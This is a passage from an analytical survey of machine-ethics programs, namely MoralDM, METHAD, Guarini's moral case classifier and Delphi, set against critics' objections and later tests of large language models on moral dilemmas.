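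The result is a set of logical statements, or predicates. For example, `(choices Sel131949 order131049)` states that ordering the convoy to the second camp is one of the options in this choice. Other predicates state that doing nothing leads to the 1,000 deaths and that the order leads to a rescue and to 100 deaths. The original story never lists doing nothing as an option, but EA NLU inferred it from the fact that the deaths will happen unless someone steps in. The first eight scenarios averaged 66 facts each, 50 taken directly from the sentences and 16 inferred.

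Tomai and Forbus later had the system choose the readings in four scenarios. It searched for a reading that supplied the information MoralDM needed, such as the options and what each one causes, and found one every time. In the most ambiguous scenario it needed about 83,000 assumptions, compared with 694 million possible combinations. A person no longer had to pick readings but still had to rewrite the stories. The search also depended on the assumption that every story presents a choice of this type.

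### Two ways to reach a decision

MoralDM then computes a utility for each option. Ordering the convoy to the second camp scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing scores −900. A number *k* between 0 and 1 sets how coarsely the program compares two utilities *A* and *B*. They count as close if

|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|).

The program starts with *k* = 1 − |A|/|B|, which is 0 here, and raises *k* when a sacred value is involved. Dehghani and colleagues report that this raises *k* to 1 in the famine story, so the program treats 900 and −900 as close.

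The published formula does not give that result, since the difference is 1,800 and the limit is 900 even when *k* is 1. The running program presumably worked a little differently. In any case, the numbers matter less than they appear to, because the two utilities mirror each other and *k* starts at 0 whether a thousand or a million lives are at stake. The outcome of the famine story depends on whether the program finds a sacred value. It finds one because its makers had stored the fact `(SacredValue Person Dying)`, as *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, 2009) shows.

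The *first-principles module* applies hand-written rules to this result. If a sacred value is involved and the utilities are close, it chooses to do nothing, so the convoy goes to the first camp. If no sacred value is involved, it chooses the option with the higher utility.

The *analogy module* separately compares the new scenario with every solved one by matching the relations in the two descriptions. In one solved scenario, an office could move its financial support from a plant with 50 workers to a plant with 500, and the stored decision is to do nothing. Doing nothing there matches leaving the convoy alone, so the module suggests leaving the convoy alone. It accepts an analogy only if the similarity score passes a threshold and the utilities compare in the same way in both scenarios. It then picks the option with the most supporting cases. If the two modules disagree, the 2008 program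 uses the answer from the rules.

Dehghani set the threshold at 0.45 after trying values from 0.35 to 0.6 on four scenarios picked at random from his test set. This is also a mild form of tailoring, because he adjusted the module on some of the questions he later used to test it.

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Rewriting the story in simplified English | A person |
| Listing the possible readings | EA NLU |
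| Choosing among the readings | A person (EA NLU in the later test) |
| Resolving "them" and inferring that doing nothing is an option | EA NLU |
| Encoding stories that EA NLU could not translate | A person, entirely by hand |
| Storing sacred values, writing the moral rules, setting the threshold | A person, once for many stories |
| Comparing the options and the stored cases | MoralDM |

### Eleven out of twelve

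The first experiment used eight scenarios, four from Ritov and Baron and four from a study by the psychologists Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich. The second used all twelve scenarios from one of Ritov and Baron's experiments.

| Experiment | Scenarios | Rules alone | Analogy alone | MoralDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

In the first experiment, the analogy module failed once because its library was still empty and twice because no stored case was similar enough. In the second, it made up for missing rules. For example, the program had no rule that Israelis may hold land sacred, but the module could still solve a scenario about Israeli settlements by comparing it with similar cases, such as one about a nature preserve. This is good evidence for case-based reasoning, since writing a rule for each such story would have been a lot of work. In *Order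 of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues call rule writing "a time consuming and error prone process".

EA NLU could not translate eight of the twelve scenarios in the second experiment, so the researchers encoded them by hand. The inputs for two-thirds of this larger test were therefore open to tailoring again.

A second reason for caution is that a program that always answered "do nothing" would probably have scored twelve out of twelve on Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, one better than MoralDM. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) used only Waldmann and Dieterich's scenarios, partly because the right answer in all the group's other dilemmas was to do nothing. Those others presumably include Ritov and Baron's twelve.

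### Accuracy against the number of cases

In the third experiment, Dehghani and colleagues tested whether the analogy module improves as its library grows. They took the eight solved scenarios from the first experiment, built every possible library of one to seven cases (254 in all), and ran the module with each library on the scenarios that library did not contain.

The share of correct answers rose steadily with library size (a correlation of 0.97), and the share of scenarios without an answer fell. The share of wrong answers went from 18 percent with one case to 25 percent with seven, a change too small to be statistically significant. According to Blass and Forbus, the module never got more than 75 percent right. With seven cases in the library there are only eight possible tests, so this means six right answers and two wrong ones.

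The curve shows that a larger library helps the module find a usable precedent. It is otherwise weak evidence about scaling, because all 1,016 tests, drawn from 254 libraries, reuse the same eight stories, which the group took from two studies and rewrote to one pattern. A library of several hundred varied cases would contain many more misleading precedents, and the steady share of wrong answers gives no reason to think that extra cases would correct the module's mistakes. The module compared each new scenario with every stored one, which takes more computation as the library grows. The curve also leaves out the work of preparing each case.

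### Stories from Iran

Dehghani also gave four of Ritov and Baron's scenarios to 270 people in Iran. Unlike the original participants, most (79 percent) of those who held human life sacred chose to divert the convoy. Many explained that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one is justified. He added rules for such sacrifices, and MoralDM then matched the Iranian answers in all four scenarios. The participants' explanations gave him an independent reason for the rules, but he wrote the rules after seeing the answers and tested them on the same scenarios.

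Stories were a more interesting way to represent a culture. Dehghani stored three well-known Iranian tales of self-sacrifice, including one about a farmer who sets fire to his coat and stands in front of a train to warn it of a landslide. When a new version changed only surface details, such as replacing the train with a bus, MoralDM used the analogy to choose sacrifice. When the man was promised fame and a cash prize, the program rejected the analogy because his intention no longer had the same moral value. Iranian participants also chose sacrifice less often in that version (56 percent, against 83 percent when only surface details changed). A single story replaced several rules, but only for close variants of that story.

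### Seven cases again

Seven years later, Blass and Forbus gave the analogy module a harder test with four pairs of scenarios that look alike but have opposite answers. In one pair, a bomb is about to kill nine guests in a restaurant. Most participants accepted throwing the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one person, but not throwing a person onto the bomb. Philosophers explain this difference with the principle of double effect, which says that harm may be permissible as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but not as the means of preventing it.

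EA NLU converted the simplified texts, and the researchers then edited the results slightly by hand, for example to state that the passengers die when a vehicle hits their bus. They also added the right choice and the reason for it to each solved case. Blass and Forbus compare this to a parent telling a child both what is right and why. In the patio case, the reason includes the statement that the harm is not the means of preventing the deaths. They correctly observe that the program followed the principle of double effect without anyone stating it as a rule, but hand-written rules had already worked out whether each harm was a means, which is the distinction the principle depends on.

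Blass and Forbus improved the program mainly by merging similar solved cases into generalizations, which keep what the cases share and give little weight to details such as bombs and buses. With seven cases in the library, the program used these generalizations to solve every scenario without comparing each new one to every stored case. When it retrieved individual cases instead, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent with four cases and then fell to 75 percent with seven, because the larger libraries held more similar cases with the opposite answer. Blass and Forbus expected accuracy to rise steadily with much larger libraries, but they did not test this and called their results preliminary.

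*MoralDM*, by Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, reports the largest library in any of these papers, eleven solved cases used in a version of the second experiment. *Making Computers Reason and Learn by Analogy*, a Neuroscience News article on Forbus's work, presents the small number as an advantage over deep learning, since "a handful of stories suffices" to match people's decisions in psychological experiments. The point has some force, because people also learn from few examples. But the test stories closely resembled the stored ones, and Blass and Forbus wanted to add cultural narratives such as Aesop's fables.

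The group's later work on ethics turned from solved dilemmas to norms that people state in words. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a program that learns norms from text and distinguishes what people usually do from what they ought to do. Olson and Forbus later added moral axioms to protect such a program from people who deliberately teach it bad norms. *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) deals with norms that come to conflict as people add exceptions or change their minds. Stating a norm takes much less work than preparing a solved case of 66 facts, but to apply the norm, a program must still recognize which situations fall under it.

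## METHAD: clinical ethics cases coded again in the 2020s

A team of ethicists and engineers at the Technical University of Munich designed METHAD to handle the variety of cases that hospital ethics committees discuss, including abortion, consent by minors and the withdrawal of treatment. When they began, they knew of only one earlier adviser for hospital dilemmas, MedEthEx, which had never got beyond an early prototype for one type of dilemma. METHAD learns from examples by a different method from MedEthEx's (Meier, Hein and colleagues, *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, 2022), but somebody still has to enter each case on a form as a list of coded answers.

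### Twenty questions about a patient

The team chose the questions by working out which variables usually come up when ethics committees discuss a case. They settled on 20 entries to limit the burden on the staff who fill in the form while still capturing what is specific to each patient.

| Part of the form | What the user enters |
|---|---|
| Health | The patient's present condition and how it would probably develop without the treatment |
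| Beneficence | How much the treatment could add to life expectancy and to quality of life, how likely each gain is, and which of the two the patient cares about more |
| Nonmaleficence | How much the treatment could take away from each, how likely each loss is, and how much risk the patient will accept |
| Autonomy | The patient's wishes, age and capacity to decide; how well any written advance directive fits the decision; how well a surrogate knows what the patient would want |

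METHAD describes a patient in more detail than MedEthEx's six numbers. It records the size and likelihood of a benefit separately, whereas MedEthEx's users had to combine them into one score. It also has four levels of decision-making capacity (not, marginally, moderately and fully capable). Doctors usually make a yes-or-no judgment, and the team offers the extra levels as an experiment.

Some entries are no easier to determine than before. Quality of life depends on the patient's own view of it, and outsiders often underestimate how good life is for people with disabilities. Meier and colleagues let the user pick whichever questionnaire suits the illness, and they would like patients to help fill in the form.

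METHAD uses three of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, as MedEthEx did. The team left out justice because neither ethicists nor national health systems agree on what makes a distribution of medical resources fair. The user therefore has to decide without help whether a treatment costs too much. METHAD also advises only on whether to carry out or continue a treatment, which covers much but not all of what ethics committees discuss.

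### How a recommendation forms in the map

A fuzzy cognitive map is a graph whose nodes stand for concepts and whose links stand for influences between them. METHAD's has 21 nodes and 54 links. Some nodes hold facts about the patient, and others stand for the three principles and the recommendation. There are too few nodes for the principles, the recommendation and all 20 entries, so the program presumably combines some entries first. The team's ethicists advised on which concepts to include and which to connect. Each link has a weight, positive if more of one concept means more of the other and negative if it means less.

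At each step, every node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it, multiplied by the weights of their links. An S-shaped function *f* then squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

new value = *f*(weight₁ × value₁ + weight₂ × value₂ + …).

The program repeats this until the values settle. The output node then gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly in favour).

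In one of the team's examples, a patient refuses a life-saving treatment. The form lists an enormous medical benefit, minimal risks and full capacity to decide. METHAD's output jumps in favour of treating the patient, then falls as the refusal takes effect, and ends up against treatment.

A miniature map with invented weights behaves in the same way. The user enters a benefit of 0.9 and a capacity of 1, on a scale from −1 (not capable) to 1 (fully capable). Benefit feeds a node for beneficence. Capacity feeds a node for autonomy, which feeds a node for following the refusal. These three links have a weight of 0.6. Beneficence feeds the output with a weight of 0.8, and following the refusal feeds it with a weight of −1. If *f*(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−5x)) and all nodes except the two entries start at 0, the values develop like this:

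| Step | Beneficence | Autonomy | Following the refusal | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.27 |

The output rises at step 2 because the benefit reaches it by a shorter path than the refusal does. It falls at step 3 and then stays at 0.27, which is advice not to treat. If the user enters "moderately capable" (1/3) instead, the final output is 0.32, and with "marginally capable" (−1/3) it is 0.57, which is advice to treat. METHAD's real weights are different, but its advice in a close case could also depend on which of two neighbouring phrases the user picks.

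### Fitting 54 weights to 69 cases

METHAD's weights come from a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with random sets of weights, finds those whose outputs come closest to the ethicists' answers, combines them into new sets, and occasionally changes some weights at random. It repeats this until the results are good enough or stop improving. The team decided against a deep neural network because it would have needed far more examples and nobody could have interpreted its nodes.

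The team considered court judgments, opinion surveys and ethics committee decisions as sources for the target answers. They chose committees because judges weigh matters that are irrelevant to medical ethics and a survey cannot convey enough detail about each patient. To limit regional influence, they took cases from seven published collections rather than their own hospital. Many cases came with a suggested solution. For the rest, the team's ethicists specified what a committee would most likely have decided, so some target answers are informed guesses. The team also entered each case's answer at the same time as its coded values, which leaves room for the tailoring that MoralDM's makers had warned about.

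The final database had 69 cases, including variants of the original cases with a single value changed, which the team added to show the program which entries matter. They split the cases three times, using two-thirds for training and one-third for testing with the same mix of case types in each part, and trained ten maps on each split. An output of 0.5 or more counted as approval of the treatment.

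| Type of case | Cases | Agreement on training cases | Agreement on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy, abortion and beginning of life | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
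| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The overall 75 percent is roughly 17 of the 23 cases in each test. This is a fair start, but always giving the more common of the two answers would score at least 50 percent. The drop from 92 percent is unsurprising because each map had more weights (54) than original training cases (about 46 at most). It is unclear from the article whether the 69 cases include the variants. If they do, near-copies of a case may have appeared in both the training and test sets, inflating the 75 percent figure.

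Refusals by competent patients caused the most trouble at first. When Jehovah's Witnesses rejected blood transfusions, METHAD's output was 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists' answer. In most training cases, a large, safe benefit coincided with treatment, and too few cases showed that a competent patient's refusal overrides that benefit. The team added variants in which autonomy decides the outcome, and refusals became the program's best category.

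MedEthEx needed only four training cases to get such refusals right, because its clauses could treat full autonomy as a threshold. METHAD's map of weighted influences can only approximate a threshold, so it needs more examples. Catching its mistake also took ethicists who already knew the right answer. Ethicists looking for other mistakes would have many more possible cases to search than the Andersons did, since even 20 questions with two possible answers each allow more than a million combinations. Meier and colleagues think METHAD needs hundreds of additional cases.

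### What the critics objected to

On the project's page, Meier and colleagues list 26 articles that comment on METHAD. A systematic review, *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, covers 44 publications, most of them about METHAD or an older proposal for predicting patients' preferences. Only one of the 44 drew on empirical research. In *Clinical Ethics – To Compute, or Not to Compute?* (2022), Meier, Hein and colleagues replied to their critics. In the abstract on PhilArchive, they divide the comments into criticism of how they developed METHAD and the general question of whether hospitals should use such systems. They had anticipated several of the objections in their first article.

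Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that the user has to enter subjective values, so the recommendation will vary with the user. Meier and colleagues had conceded that some entries are open to interpretation, and they wanted both the cases and the people entering the data to be representative. But they report no test in which two people code the same patient, though such a test would need no new software.

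Coin and Dubljević also think that METHAD leans towards treatment because its output has no neutral midpoint. This seems a minor fault, since only an output of exactly 0.5 would be neutral yet count as approval, and the user sees the number, which Meier and colleagues present as a way of spotting borderline cases. Coin and Dubljević also give a better explanation for a lean, that most of the form concerns good and bad outcomes while fairness is missing. The early trouble with Jehovah's Witnesses fits this. Coin and Dubljević's own model scores the agent, the deed and the consequences, with 0 for anything unknown. It needs an encoder too, although they would test the scores on large groups of people before relying on them.

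Missing context is harder to repair. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* (Byrnes and Robinson, 2025) describes a 17-year-old who had taken HIV drugs all his life and began to refuse them during a hospital stay. He understood his situation well. The nurses were distressed at the thought of either letting him stop or forcing him to continue. The hospital's ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes force a life-saving drug on a distressed patient, especially when one dose is enough. But this patient would have needed force twice a day indefinitely, and the drugs could not help him in the long run without his cooperation.

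METHAD's form has no question about how often staff would have to use force. A user could account for this by lowering the likelihood of a benefit or entering a loss in quality of life, but only after realizing that it matters, and the nurses had needed an ethicist for that. Meier and colleagues acknowledge the general danger of leaving something out of the form. Without an entry for lost quality of life, they write, the program would learn to recommend an extra year of life even if it meant excruciating pain. They expect larger clinical trials to show whether the form needs more entries. People can add nodes to the map, but they then have the usual work of recoding the stored cases.

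Byrnes and Robinson also ask how much authority a recommendation should have. If clinicians are free to ignore it, they will follow it only when they already agree, so they might as well not have asked. If they have to follow it, nobody can stop a bad recommendation, even one caused by a typing error. Clinicians can also ignore a human ethicist, but an ethicist offers reasons that they have to answer, and learns about the patient from talking to them. Hospitals could employ ethicists to check the program, but its main attraction is that it would save the cost of employing them.

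Meier and colleagues chose to make METHAD's advice non-binding so that clinicians can override it, and they rule out unsupervised use for the foreseeable future. They suggest using METHAD to train students, or to give patients and relatives informal guidance on matters too minor for a committee.

Non-binding advice is more useful than Byrnes and Robinson suggest, because an unexpected recommendation can make people go over a case again. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, argue that METHAD could help even a committee that rejects its answer, since a committee that gives more weight to beneficence than the map does has the opportunity to explain why. Byrnes and Robinson reply, in effect, that weights show which consideration prevailed but not why it should have. A committee can supply that reason itself, but a nurse on a night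 shift in a hospital without an ethicist often can't, and Byrnes and Robinson expect rural and underfunded hospitals to find such programs most tempting.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues are less hopeful about accuracy. Software that reads lung scans can outperform radiologists because later diagnoses reveal which early scans the radiologists misread. METHAD can learn only from ethicists' verdicts, so at best it will match them. Its training cases are also fairly clear, and the same weights may not suit a case like Charlie Gard's, where the question was whether a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life was worth three months of painful intensive care for a child. Meier and colleagues aimed only to replicate committees' judgments, and their critics agree that this would still help when there is no time to convene a committee. *The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist* (2022)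 raises doubts about whether the training sources are representative and whether anyone can program the four principles at all.

### From coded forms to plain text

METHAD remained a pilot. Hein, Meier and colleagues (2022) described the technical side in *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics*. According to Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, the team wanted to show what such a system could look like and did not think machine intelligence was ready to judge real patients' cases. Meier and Hein (2023) presented the project again in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, without new results. In *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, Meier (2026) still gives the 75 percent figure and mentions no larger set of cases. Meier would leave real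 decisions to people for now.

By then the obvious alternative to METHAD was a chatbot, which doesn't require users to fill in a form. Meier's comparison relies on a 2023 test in which Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave GPT-4 a single case in three sentences. In the case, a woman in labour at 36 weeks needs a caesarean section because of a complication that could endanger her and the baby, but she refuses and insists on a vaginal delivery. GPT-4 answered with a paragraph on each of the four principles.

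Meier thinks GPT-4 handled beneficence and justice well but repeatedly confused what the woman wanted with what was medically advisable. It also treated overriding her wishes for her own sake as equivalent to overriding them for the baby's. Meier holds that only the danger to the baby could justify overriding her, since a competent patient may refuse treatment even if she dies as a result. METHAD had made the same mistake before the team added more cases. GPT-4 also did not say what the obstetrician should do, which Meier attributes to the restrictions companies place on their chatbots.

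This is weak evidence about today's language models. GPT-4 is several generations old, and Meier warns that one model's faults need not recur in its successors. Researchers who tested GPT-4 on medical ethics in 2023 described the results on a BMJ blog as a mix of promise and caution, but those results are equally dated. One essay-style answer also can't be compared with a percentage over 69 cases. A fairer test would give a current model the original text of those cases, ask it for a number between 0 and 1, and count how often it agrees with the ethicists. That test would still need care because the cases come from published books that the model may have seen in training.

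A user who describes a case in plain text doesn't have to code it, but still has to choose which facts to include. The three sentences about the woman in labour leave out how likely and how grave the danger is, and why she refuses. METHAD's form includes the first two, so a user would at least notice that they were missing. A chatbot could ask for all three, but somebody would still have to talk to her. Krohmal, in *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, says that such conversations very often resolve a disagreement or turn up a fact that changes the answer.

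Meier's ideal tool would combine METHAD's definite number with a chatbot's explanation in words. Byrnes and Robinson had already rejected this combination. They imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, and then looks up respectable reasons for it. The reasons may be good, but they are not why he recommended it. In the same way, a chatbot could generate reasons for METHAD's answer without any information about what had produced it.

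How much this matters depends on what the clinicians want from the explanation. If they want a sound argument for a course of action, they can judge the argument on its merits, whatever produced the number, but then they hardly need the number. If they want to know whether METHAD's number properly reflects this patient's circumstances, they can't learn that from a chatbot's essay and would have to check the 20 entries.

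## Learning moral judgment from raw text

A program can also learn moral judgments without anyone scoring duties. In 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini published a small neural network that classified cases of killing and letting die as permissible or impermissible. He was testing the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's suggestion that such networks might show how people learn right from wrong without general principles. The network learned from examples how much weight to give each consideration, but Guarini still coded every case by hand.

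Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes a later version called the Moral Case Classifier. In every case, either Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases add one or more of six motives, such as making money or self-defence, and one or more of eight consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. With at most one motive and one consequence per case, there are 2 × 2 × 7 × 9 = 252 possible cases, and combining several allows more.

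The network receives "Jill kills Jack in self-defence" not as text but as four patterns, one after another, for "Jill", "kills", "Jack" and "in self-defence". Each phrase has a fixed pattern of eight numbers. The 24 hidden units combine each new pattern with a copy of their own previous values, so by the end they represent the whole case. A single output unit then gives the verdict, with a target of 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible.

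Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Training was slow and sometimes failed when he supplied a verdict only at the end of each case. It went far better when he also supplied verdicts along the way, for example on "Jill kills Jack" before the network received the motive, but this required more human judgments per case. He then compared the hidden-unit values for all 326 cases. The direction in which the cases differed most also separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones, although he had given the network no information about which cases were alike.

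Some of the cases imitate an argument by the philosopher Judith Thomson. In it, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected a violinist to your kidneys, and he will die if you walk away. Thomson compares this to a pregnancy that results from rape. Guarini trained the network to treat walking away as permissible and killing to escape such a burden as impermissible, as many opponents of abortion would. In one case, Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden, which also spares her nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, but its hidden-layer values were closer to those of the permissible cases. Guarini suggests that something similar may happen in people who change their minds because of Thomson's argument.

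This is an attractive idea about how people see analogies, but the experiment provides only limited evidence about moral competence. Guarini chose the verdicts to represent one moral outlook, so the results show that a network can learn that outlook, not that ethicists would agree with it. He also acknowledges that the network cannot give reasons. Any consideration beyond the 14 motives and consequences would need a new pattern and more training.

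### From coded phrases to sentences

By 2020, researchers could train a model directly on sentences, without having to decide which features each one contained. They started with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, then trained it further on short descriptions paired with human judgments.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), by Dan Hendrycks, Collin Burns and colleagues, introduced a dataset called ETHICS. It has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, deontology (the ethics of duties), virtue ethics, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The dataset is meant to measure how well a model grasps widely shared values in everyday situations. The paper described the performance of language models at the time as "low but promising".

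Three years later, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023), in *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, found that GPT-4 did much better than earlier models. They concluded that learning common human values is not the hard problem for AI ethics. They improved the results further by explaining in the prompt the context in which people had made the judgments, and by including similar examples from the training set. They found these examples by converting texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts are similar. Using similar examples in this way is a form of case-based reasoning, except that no designer chose the features that make two cases similar.

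### Delphi and its 1.7 million judgments

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi in October 2021 with a public website where anyone could type in a situation. The first paper on Delphi was *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published a journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025.

Delphi's developers began with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5 that had already been trained to answer commonsense questions. They trained it for about three days on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million judgments they had compiled from existing datasets. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a collection of everyday rules of thumb, and only about 21,000 from ETHICS. Given a phrase, Delphi outputs a label (positive, neutral or negative) and a short comment. For "ignoring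 a phone call from my friend", the comment is "it's rude". If the user adds "with whom I just had a fight", it changes to "it's ok". A GenEth user would have needed a feature for quarrels to get the same change.

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8 percent accurate on examples it had not seen. Crowd workers found 91.2 percent of its open-ended answers and 94.3 percent of its yes-or-no answers plausible, and the reported accuracy is the average of the two. Delphi's choice among the three labels matched the collected judgments 80.4 percent of the time, compared with 40.6 percent for always choosing the most common label.

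GPT-4 scored 79.5 percent without examples. GPT-3, an older model, scored 60.2 percent with none and 82.8 percent with thirty. Part of Delphi's lead therefore probably came from learning the conventions of this collection, such as when its annotators called something neutral. On 259 situations that the team wrote specially, adding and changing details, Delphi scored 88.7 percent and GPT-3 scored at most 75.4 percent.

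Small changes of wording could also reverse Delphi's verdicts for no good reason. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* lists several of these failures:

| Situation | Delphi's answer | Changed wording | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising drums at 12:15 pm | Okay | At 12:30 pm | Rude |
| Torturing a cat in secret | Cruel | If others don't see it | Okay |
| Performing genocide | Wrong | If it creates jobs | Okay |

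Delphi also misjudged amounts of money. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, it rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. The team found that harmless phrases that usually accompany good actions, such as "creating jobs", could outweigh a terrible action in the same sentence.

The hand-coded programs had the opposite weakness, because a fixed set of features excludes relevant details along with irrelevant ones. MedEthEx has no feature for contagion, but a remark about jobs couldn't change its output either. Delphi accepted any text, so it had to learn from examples which details don't matter, and it learned this imperfectly.

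The judgments also came from a narrow group, mostly educated white crowd workers in the United States. Delphi rated eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean. The team tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3 percent of the statements overall and 6.1 percent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the team changed "have" to "should have", the overall disagreement rate fell to 0.2 percent. Some of the apparent bias therefore came from Delphi treating the statements as descriptions of how the world is, although disagreements about homeless people and North Koreans remained.

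### Can an average of opinions be a moral judgment?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that better accuracy would not make Delphi acceptable. They point out that all of its source collections took at least some situations from Reddit, and that three relied heavily on a forum where people ask whether they were to blame in a quarrel. Many of the judgments weren't moral. For example, Delphi rated drinking soy milk with a soy allergy as bad, which is health advice. The situations were also short phrases without context, and Talat and colleagues doubt that anyone can determine beforehand which context a moral decision requires. The designers of feature vocabularies had faced the same problem.

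They objected mainly to averaging opinions. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average comes close to the true weight, but Talat and colleagues argue that moral questions have no such measurable answer. The average tends to reflect the status quo, and majorities have approved of slavery and discrimination against Roma people. Societies correct such views through debate, but people cannot debate with a program that only issues verdicts. Talat and colleagues also rejected the team's claim that Delphi only describes people's opinions, since a judgment such as "it's rude" expresses a norm.

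Delphi's developers replied in a later version of their paper. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports common moral views in many countries without endorsing them, and they reject using Delphi for advice. They also argue that conflicting judgments are a normal starting point, because moral philosophers begin with inconsistent intuitions and work towards consistent principles. They concede that Delphi does not complete that process.

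The comparison of Delphi to a survey is only partly convincing, because a survey shows how many people hold each view, while Delphi gives a single answer that reads like a verdict. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment on a similar risk, in which participants received advice from ChatGPT against sacrificing one person to save five. The advice influenced their judgments whether or not it came with an argument. A disclaimer on a website may not prevent such influence.

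The developers' reply about averaging is close to the ox example. They suggest, without committing themselves to the view, that if moral questions have true answers, many judgments together might approach the truth, as many guesses do when people estimate the number of marbles in a jar. Even if moral truths exist, averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person, not those that a whole population shares, such as the once common belief that slavery was acceptable. Jiang and colleagues accept that their method is vulnerable to shared prejudice.

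### Why learning alone may not be enough

Eight months before Delphi's release, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argued in *Taking Principles Seriously* that no amount of learning from people's judgments is enough. A learning system reproduces the faults of its examples. When Twitter users sent racist messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, Tay began sending them too. Choosing better people to learn from does not solve the problem, because everyone has unconscious biases. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which irrelevant factors swayed professional ethicists about as much as they swayed other people. Unlike the research that Hooker and Kim had used against the Andersons, these studies tested ethicists' judgments directly.

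Someone has to decide which examples are good enough for a program to learn from, and that requires a moral principle. Getting that principle from the program trained on those examples would be circular. Kim and colleagues connect this to an old point in philosophy, that facts about what people do or believe cannot by themselves establish what anyone ought to do. A designer could add the premise that machines ought to have people's values, but the data cannot justify that premise.

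They propose that designers write ethical principles in formal logic, and that machine learning only help establish the facts needed to apply them. An action plan states an action and the reasons for it, in the form "if these facts hold, do this". Three principles then determine what must be true for the plan to be ethical. They concern whether everyone with the same reasons could act on them, whether the action respects other people's autonomy, and whether it maximizes benefit. In Hooker and Kim's example, an ambulance driver wants to use the siren because he is late. The first principle requires that sirens would still clear the road if every driver with that reason used them. A program could learn whether they would from data on traffic and policing.

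Their argument is a strong account of what would justify a program's verdicts, but it matters less if the program only has to predict what most people would find rude. It also applies to MedEthEx and METHAD, whose standard is expert consensus, because agreement among ethicists is only a fact about what ethicists believe. But the proposal brings back some of the encoding, because a person still has to state the driver's real reasons at the right level of detail. Philosophers would also have to agree on the three principles.

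Jiang and colleagues accepted part of this reasoning, which they trace to John Rawls's view that ethics must work both from judgments about cases and from principles. They built a hybrid version of Delphi with ten hand-written moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The hybrid breaks a sentence into parts and collects Delphi's judgments on the whole sentence, its parts and several paraphrases. It then looks for the verdict that best fits these judgments and the rules. For "mass genocide for greater good", the rule against killing counts against Delphi's favourable view of a greater good. The hybrid was 3.7 percent more accurate than Delphi on deliberately difficult questions and 2 percent less accurate on ordinary ones. Users can also see which rules and judgments contributed to an answer.

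### Current language models and professional philosophers

General-purpose language models have since replaced specialised ones like Delphi for most questions. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, 2025) compared models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Their ethical judgments were broadly similar, usually stressing fairness, harm reduction and the particular circumstances. This is weaker evidence than agreement among eight ethicists would be, because the companies train their models on much of the same text and in similar ways.

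The most demanding comparison with experts uses MoReBench, a 2025 collection of 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, professional philosophers wrote a checklist of 10 to 30 weighted points that a good analysis should cover. A language model marks other models' analyses against the checklist. In the original test, the strongest models covered only about 60 to 75 percent.

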